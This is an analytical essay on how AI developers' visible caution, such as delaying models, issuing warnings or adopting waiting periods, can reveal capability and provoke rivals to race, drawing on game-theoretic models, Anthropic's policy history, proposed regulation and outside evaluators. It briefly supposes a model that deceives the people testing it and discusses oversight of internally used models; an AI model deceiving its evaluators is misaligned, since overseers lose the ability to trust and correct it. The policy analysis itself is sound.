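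If Anthropic ever invoked the commitment that applies when it is ahead, outsiders could infer from its caution that the company believed it had both a very powerful model and a large lead, because the policy requires both. Amodei did not need this commitment to justify the November delay, which he presented as voluntary.

The commitment also makes the length of a delay depend on how fast rivals move. In the worked case, a leader that waited until its rival was about to catch up would wait eight weeks if the rival kept to its plan, but only five if the rival sped up by three weeks.

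It is hard to tell how much the weaker pledge changed Anthropic's behaviour. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July, then paused some training in the summer and delayed its next model in November. It was evidently still willing to delay without a firm promise. But a promise would matter most when a delay was expensive, and the six-week delay may not have been expensive enough to test that willingness.

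### When rivals know each other's progress

Rivals can infer from a cautious decision how far ahead the leader is. Theorists disagree about whether this knowledge makes a race more dangerous. Their models mostly measure the risk of a disaster rather than when a capability arrives. Ding's theorem that warnings sent without an outside reward reduce risk also concerns the risk of a disaster.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. "Enmity" measures how much teams mind losing, from 0, where they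 don't care who wins, to 1, where they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. At any higher level of safety, the second team would gain by cutting its own safety enough to win. With enmity at 1, a lead of 0.25 gives a 75% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 gives a 20% chance.

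Knowing more about teams' capabilities can therefore increase the risk of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, two teams with enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2 face no risk if neither knows any team's capability, including its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both know everything. At lower levels of enmity, it is sometimes safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. With both enmity and maximum capability at 0.5, the risk is 67% when capabilities are public and 78% when they are private.

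In this model, a leader can take more safety precautions when it is further ahead. This gives some theoretical support to the idea that caution indicates a lead. But in the public version, the teams already know each other's capabilities, so they don't need to infer them from caution.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager object that the more capable team wouldn't always win a real race. In their model, its chance of winning depends on how "decisive" the race is. A state ahead by 0.5 in performance wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and over 99% when it is 10. When capabilities are public, states that discover they are far apart compete less, while states that discover they are close may cut safety drastically. The first effect is larger unless the race is highly decisive, so public knowledge is usually safer than private knowledge.

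Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out in their plain summary that leading AI laboratories had published results about their capabilities and still invested in safety, contrary to what the earlier model predicts. It is unclear how decisive the current AI race is. The researchers expect small advantages to count for more when a technology builds on an earlier one, and AI developers do improve existing designs. But a developer that comes second can still earn a lot of money, so it has less reason to take desperate risks.

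In both models, each competitor chooses its level of safety only once. A company that can respond to its rival over time may do better by holding back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They reply, writing mostly about nations, that one side's choice can influence the other's. Racing makes an opponent more likely to race, so this influence should count against racing as well as against any caution that alarms rivals.

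*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes when restraint can last. In the model, two companies each choose a development speed from zero to one, while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed, *g*, below the companies' maximum. Whenever the more advanced company's capability exceeds what safety knowledge can handle, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

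In a strategy called pacing, the company that is behind races until it catches up. Meanwhile, the leader may first race a little further ahead, but then it slows to the speed at which safety knowledge advances, or stops. Once the two are level, neither goes faster than safety knowledge allows, unless safety has already fallen too far behind.

Whether this works depends on how dangerous racing is. Let α be the rate at which a company's profits grow as its own capability increases, and β the rate at which they shrink as its rival's capability increases.

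| Effective risk from racing | Which strategies are stable |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing, but not pacing |
| Between that and (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing, but not racing |

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Both companies would then prefer pacing to racing, but the leader will slow down only if it expects its rival to stop once it catches up. Against a rival that never stops, the leader's payoff is 0.3396 if it slows down until the rival catches up and 0.3448 if it races from the start, so racing is better, though only by about 1.5%.

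Pursuit by a rival can be part of a successful slowdown. If the rival goes at full speed but stops when it catches up with the leader, the most advanced capability in the world arrives no sooner. So evidence that a rival sped up after a cautious decision wouldn't be enough to show that the caution had failed. We would also need to know what the rival did after catching up.

A warning could also help by convincing a rival that racing is more dangerous than it had thought. If the rival had put the risk below the lower limit, the warning might make pacing possible. This goes beyond the paper, in which both companies already know the risk and can see each other's capabilities.

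Hidden progress makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also analyse a version of their model in which companies see a rival's progress only after a fixed lag. If *g* is 0.5 and the lag is six months, a company that secretly races can gain a lead worth three months of full-speed development before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, a long enough lag makes pacing unworkable. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals is usually dangerous, because the teams in their model can use it only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can also use it to check that a rival is still holding back.

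### The race to the top

Anthropic's strategy depends on the hope that its example will counter the feedback loop. Amodei calls this the "Race to the Top" and argues that a leading company can raise safety standards throughout the industry by showing that responsible practices are possible. Other companies may adopt the safety methods it publishes, and they may also copy its practices to compete for staff and customers.

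When job candidates tell him they are joining because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies become "much more interested" in the practice. He thinks people underestimate this effect because it is decentralised and often implicit. Those features also make the effect hard for anyone outside the companies to check.

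The history of the Responsible Scaling Policy is better evidence. According to Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of the first version, and some companies also introduced filters to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union later began requiring developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks. thezvi, who criticised the policy's new version, credits Anthropic with getting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write frameworks.

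But a framework is much easier to copy than a delay, because rivals can publish a document without slowing down. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI echoed the call for guardrails the same day Anthropic announced its delay in November. That response was friendlier than open pursuit, but it didn't commit OpenAI to a delay. If companies do copy the leader's promises, they may also copy its decision to weaken them, so the February revision could have lowered standards elsewhere.

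Anthropic's critics have a more basic objection, mainly to its pursuit of the lead. Nolan reported that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company, some of them arguing that it had pushed the industry closer to AI that improves itself. On the day of its stock market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on work on such AI. Amodei accepts that his strategy works best for a company that is ahead, and that being ahead accelerates the field. If Anthropic's lead speeds up rivals more than its example restrains them, the strategy fails even if every cautious decision does some good.

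If the rival in the worked case copied the six-week delay, it would finish in week 14 instead of week 8. The leader would still finish in week 6, so the capability would arrive only 0.6 weeks later than in the original example. Imitation would help more by letting the leader hold the model back for up to eight more weeks without being overtaken if its safety tests went badly.

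## How a developer can be cautious without provoking a race

A developer that wants people to believe it is responsible must take visible precautions that a careless company would not pay for. Caution that nobody notices cannot reassure the public or give other companies an example to copy. But when a developer visibly gives up revenue to hold back a model, its rivals may conclude that the model is powerful.

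The proposed remedies either let a developer show that it is being careful without also revealing how capable its AI is, or limit what rivals can do once they have seen evidence of both.

### Signals that cost something

*Decoding Intentions* (2023) examines how governments and companies can make their intentions on AI believable. Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner wrote it for CSET, a research centre on technology and security at Georgetown University. The paper defines a costly signal as a statement or action whose sender would suffer political, reputational or financial harm for failing to follow through. It distinguishes four kinds by when that harm occurs.

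| Kind of signal | When the sender pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks a public commitment | A public promise to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens afterwards | Large testing facilities, registration of algorithms |
| Instalment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification, accounting for the chips in data centres |
| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover some of the money | Research into models that people can interpret |

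Rivals learn more from some precautions than from others. When a company builds a testing facility, its rivals learn little about how good its latest model is. A promise made before training begins can't reveal results that don't exist yet. Withholding a finished model gives away much more, because by then the developer has seen what the model can do. So a developer that doesn't want to alarm its rivals should take the steps that make its caution credible as early as possible, before it has results.

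The report's example of a cautious AI company, however, is one that held back a finished model. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. Anthropic said it had first used the model for safety research, then released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the lost revenue as an instalment cost, and contrasted Anthropic's patience with the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT seemed to have set off. They thought hardly anyone had noticed, because Anthropic had put its explanation in the middle of a long document on its website.

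Few people noticed Anthropic's delay, so it probably didn't make any rival hurry. It also earned the company little credit and set no visible example, and OpenAI started the chatbot race anyway.

Anthropic waited to release Claude until another company had a similar product, so rivals also learned little from its release. A developer could make this a general policy by matching the best public models and never going beyond them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic's attempt to lead by example makes others race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that Anthropic could set the example from second place. Amodei accepts that a company can set an example without being the leader, but thinks the effect is weaker.

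Toner was on OpenAI's board when the report came out in October 2023. According to the *New York Times*, Altman complained that it criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI. He told colleagues that any criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight. Toner defended the report as academic analysis. The argument was part of the background to the board's dismissal of Altman that November, a decision that was reversed within days.

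Altman objected to a board member making the comparison more than to the theory of signals behind it. Still, his objection shows that one company's caution can embarrass another even when it reveals nothing new about technology. The embarrassed company might become more careful, or it might try to discredit the caution.

### Warning defenders in private

A developer can share its concerns with only the people who need to act on them. Security researchers already treat software flaws this way, telling the maker privately and publishing only after the maker has had time to fix them.

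Ding adds a confidential channel to the model of two laboratories and assumes that B never finds out about the reports A sends through it. These reports reach fewer defenders than public warnings do. In the example, each report lowers the probability of an accident by 2 percentage points instead of 3, so A's gain from reporting falls from 4 to 3.75.

With both channels open, B accelerates after 8.3% of public warnings, down from 60.6%. An advanced laboratory gives up 0.25 by reporting confidentially but loses 3 if it warns publicly and B accelerates, so it prefers the confidential channel whenever the chance that B accelerates is above 0.25/3, or 8.3%. If B accelerated more often than that, every advanced laboratory would report confidentially. Only less advanced laboratories would then warn publicly, and B would have no reason to accelerate in response.

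Ding's formulas give the following changes in accidents per 10,000 projects, for the outside reward in the example and for a larger one. In each case, the reward is the same through both channels.

| Channels open to A | Outside reward of 3.25 | Outside reward of 6.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Public warnings only | −2.4 | +7.7 |
| Confidential reports only | −12.5 | −22.5 |
| Both | −15.9 | −28.4 |

Most of the benefit comes from public warnings that no longer provoke B. With the smaller reward and both channels open, these warnings account for about 13 of the 16 accidents avoided. The larger reward also no longer does harm, because pursuit stays at 8.3% however large a reward both channels offer.

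But this requires someone to reward reports that the public never sees. If A's outside reward is good publicity, A can't earn it with a confidential report. A would then gain only 0.5 from the confidential channel, no laboratory would use it, and pursuit would go back to 60.6%. Advanced laboratories would begin to switch only if the confidential reward were a little more than half the public one. A government could pay that, and so could software companies, many of which already offer bounties for flaws.

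Keeping the reports secret may be harder. Anthropic's draft post about Mythos leaked before the company announced anything. Project Glasswing's launch partners included Google and Microsoft, which build their own AI models, so some of the defenders who most needed the warning were also competitors. Anthropic could have told each company only about flaws in that company's products, but a company that suddenly receives hundreds of excellent bug reports can guess that an AI model found them.

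Confidential warnings make most sense when a particular party can fix the danger. If a developer finds that its model deceives the people testing it, no software maker can issue a patch. Regulators and other developers could use the finding, but it might alarm those other developers.

### Publishing the danger without the scores

*The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland publication on how organisations adopt AI, says Anthropic took an unusual step in publishing a full system card for Mythos, a model it did not intend to release. A shorter document could have described the danger and what defenders should do, and left out the benchmark results.

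A warning can reveal a model's capability even without performance figures. Ding's public warnings contain none, yet they raise B's estimate of the probability that A is advanced from 22% to 60%. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, it gave only a category, but outsiders could tell that few ordinary models would come near it. The more specific a developer is about a dangerous capability, the more it reveals about the model.

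Leaving out the test results and confirmed flaws would also have made the warning easier to dismiss, because they were the main evidence against critics who suspected Anthropic of hype. A sceptical software maker might then have been slower to start patching.

A developer could reasonably publish the results that bear on the danger, such as how often Mythos could turn a flaw into a working exploit, and leave out the rest. The developer gives up little by doing this and doesn't need other companies to agree. But the benefit may be small, since a rival impressed by the exploits would not need a mathematical olympiad score to conclude that the model is capable.

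For the results it holds back, the developer could use the method Carlini and colleagues used for unpatched flaws. It would publish a hash of the full test report alongside the warning, then release the report some months later. Until then, when the warning mattered most, readers would still have to take it partly on trust.

### Waiting every time

Outsiders learn from a delay because the developer could have gone ahead. If it waited the same length of time after every model, they would learn nothing from any one delay.

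In the earlier example, outsiders put the chance that a developer was well ahead at 30%, then raised it to 46% after a voluntary delay. If the developer delayed every model, their estimate would stay at 30%.

A fixed rule also lets a developer show responsibility before it knows how good the next model will be. The commitment is a case of tying hands, because outsiders can see it and breaking it would be embarrassing. But the developer makes the commitment only once, and when it pauses later, it is just doing what it said it would do.

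Anthropic's new waiting period partly fits this description. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research meant to improve later models, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called the wait an experiment and said it might get longer. It is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better AI models, and it doesn't require the company to postpone a product.

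The rule covers only models that advance the frontier, which is a weakness if the aim is to avoid giving signals. If Anthropic announced that a wait had begun, rivals would learn that it thinks it has such a model. If the rule covered every large training run, they would learn only that a run had finished. Anthropic could also wait without announcing it, and rivals might never notice, since the wait concerns only what happens inside the company. But then the public couldn't tell whether Anthropic was actually waiting.

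When a standard wait replaces voluntary delays, extending that wait can be stronger evidence that a developer is well ahead than a voluntary delay was. Suppose a developer well ahead extends its wait 20% of the time and any other developer does so 5% of the time. After an extension, outsiders should put the chance that the developer is well ahead at 63%, compared with 46% after an ordinary voluntary delay. The standard wait should therefore be long enough that developers seldom need to extend it.

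Fourteen days may be too short for that. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) pointed out that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the industry, and took the gap as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up. That seems fair, because if the leading American developers are only a few months apart, one that alone waited 90 days after each new model could lose much of its lead.

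Waiting before using a new model may slow a developer less than it seems. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested waiting periods in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, which predicts how quickly AI will automate its own development. A 14-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. The effect is limited because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

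Amodei has written that an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals in their current form would not provide that much time. Their numbers depend on a forecast of how AI will speed up research, which nobody can yet check. If the numbers are roughly right, a developer could wait briefly on its own without giving rivals much advantage. But because the developer would lose so little by waiting, the wait is weak evidence that it would accept a large loss for safety.

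Outsiders also have to believe that the developer will keep its promise. Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026 made this harder. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, saw the company as dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She also thought Anthropic pays too much attention to future catastrophes and too little to present harms. But even someone who trusts Anthropic's motives could doubt that it will keep its next commitment after softening this one under competitive pressure.

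### Binding every developer

If a law requires all developers to pause, outsiders can infer little about a company's capability from its pause, because the company didn't choose it. The law also directly limits how rivals can race. If every developer must wait 60 days before using its newest model to work on the next one, a rival can't respond to a competitor by skipping the wait, although it could still buy more chips.

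Amodei proposed three steps in September, in the first of his two essays on pacing. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators continuing access to its work. Companies in democratic countries would then agree, with government help, on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

The November essay developed this into an outline for an American law. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to testing and auditing, and accept embedded evaluators. The law would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and set up a way to pace frontier development as a whole. Constantin reports that companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use one internally. This timing matters because a test shortly before release comes too late to affect what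 a company does with a model internally.

Amodei also opposes letting companies escape liability just because they comply with the law, and Mowshowitz quotes the passage and agrees. This position fits Ding's model, in which legal protection for companies that report is one of the outside rewards that can make warnings harmful. If compliance earned no protection, a company would have less reason to issue warnings for its own benefit.

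The closest thing to a common rule so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Because the six companies have the same deadlines, rivals can't infer anything from one of them hiring an auditor. But the deadlines don't require anyone to slow down, and a company can abandon a voluntary commitment.

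#### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, because customers end up with less choice or higher prices. If AI companies agreed to delay better models without waiting for Congress to act, their decision could look like that kind of agreement, whatever their motive.

Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, recorded that Amodei published his essay on a Saturday morning and that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with it by that night. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier.

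On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

The subscribers may struggle to prove their case, because people can support the same idea in public without having agreed to do anything. But the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage such statements. A developer can avoid antitrust trouble by pausing alone, though rivals may then read the pause as a sign of capability. A joint pause doesn't draw attention to any one developer, but it risks more lawsuits.

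A statute would avoid both problems because each company would be obeying the government rather than keeping a bargain with its competitors. A waiver would be quicker, but it could protect agreements that have little to do with safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could at least tell companies whether they may exchange test results or compare the lengths of their waiting periods.

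#### Who benefits from the rules

According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the companies they should restrain. Terry (2026) wrote in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, an article in the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals had met with a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

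Criticism also came from people who want stricter regulation. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the dangers worse, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. One can accept this objection to Amodei's influence over the rules and still want most of the rules he proposes.

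Some of those rules would suit a leading company. If a leader and a rival eight weeks behind both have to wait six weeks, the leader is delayed but keeps its eight-week lead. Audits and embedded evaluators are also a greater burden for small companies than for one worth over a trillion dollars.

The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. If the law copied Anthropic's rule and covered only models that advance the frontier, it would restrict whichever company was ahead. Competitors could keep using their newest models for research and catch up. So the charge has some merit against parts of the plan, but it doesn't justify rejecting all of it.

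#### Developers in other countries

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. In June, Anthropic said that a meaningful slowdown would need several well-resourced laboratories in more than one country to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The council used Anthropic's statement to argue that the race can't slow down.

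A slowdown doesn't have to include everyone to be useful. A developer acting alone can hold back a capability only until its nearest rival reaches it. If a law binds the nearest rivals too, the delay can last until the best developer outside the law catches up. Suppose the next American developer is eight weeks behind the leader and the best foreign one is 30 weeks behind. A law binding American developers would then raise the longest possible delay from eight weeks to 30. Amodei argues that export controls on chips can help preserve that kind of gap, and that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions.

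### Letting outsiders confirm the reason

Delays are easy to fake. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023), a theoretical paper on how companies can show good intentions, uses "fakeability" to mean how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it stands for. If investors reward safety pauses, more companies will be tempted to fake them.

Amodei's first step would give outside evaluators employee-like access to a company so that they could verify its safety commitments and report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals, and agreed in October to an assessment by METR.

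If an evaluator confirmed that a developer was delaying a model for safety, the public would trust the developer more, but the delay would also be a stronger sign of capability because false claims would be ruled out. In the earlier example of withheld models, if a quarter of the developers in trouble falsely cited safety as their reason, ruling out their claims would raise the chance that a withheld model was exceptional from 46% to 63%.

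METR's work for Anthropic had a similar side effect. Its November estimate of how fast the company's models were improving was useful to the public, but a rival could learn more about Anthropic's progress from that estimate than from a six-week delay.

An evaluator's public statements therefore matter as much as its access. It could confirm that a developer had kept to its waiting period, or that a pause began before a certain date, without disclosing how the model performed. It could send the full findings to a regulator. This arrangement would work best alongside a common rule, because the evaluator would then only have to report whether each company was following it.

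Evaluators can also reassure rivals that a developer has slowed down. A developer that announces a pause might secretly keep training, and a rival that suspects this has a reason to keep going too. According to a Scientific American article on Anthropic's June proposal, the company believed that laboratories would need a credible way to show they had slowed. The article also quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, who doubted that the call was genuine and thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead." An evaluator inside the company could settle whether it had slowed down, so Giansiracusa would not have to rely on Amodei's essays.

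Outside evaluation requires the developer to give up some secrecy, and the evaluators have to stay independent of a company that may be paying them. Rivals also need to accept outside evaluators. If only one company does, its competitors learn that it has slowed down and can use the time to overtake it.

### What the public loses

Every method of making caution quieter also keeps information from people who may need it. A hospital that runs vulnerable software can't protect itself if only the software's maker receives the warning. Legislators who never hear that developers are holding back dangerous models have less reason to regulate them. Amodei himself counts publishing detailed risk analyses among the ways a company can improve public oversight.

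Outsiders lose the most information when a developer hides pauses involving models it uses only internally, because customers and independent researchers can't test those models. CSET's *AI Governance* summarises an article in which Toner argues that the attack on Hugging Face exposed a blind spot in AI policy, and that oversight has to cover the advanced models companies use themselves as well as pre-release testing. A developer that hid its internal pauses to avoid alarming rivals would make this blind spot larger.

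A company that doesn't want to admit to an accident can also use the risk of a race as an excuse for secrecy, and outsiders will find that hard to dispute. OpenAI disclosed the summer's incidents on government websites only in late September. Nothing suggests that it waited for fear of provoking competitors, but a general practice of quiet caution would make such delays easier to defend.

Ding suggests that an oversight body could hold confidential records of every safety evaluation, which companies would have to submit. In the model's example, publishing every finding leads to 20 more accidents per 10,000 projects. If the regulator instead passed every finding to defenders in confidence, there would be 40 fewer, assuming this gave two thirds of the protection of a public warning. The regulator would also see findings that developers now keep to themselves.

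But the public would then depend on a regulator whose work it couldn't see. Software security partly solves this problem with publication deadlines. Google's Project Zero normally gives a software maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. A regulator could do the same with safety findings, and extend the deadline if a danger still couldn't be fixed. If leading developers remain only a few months apart, most of what a rival could have learned about capability would be out of date by then. The public would still learn what had gone wrong and who had known about it.
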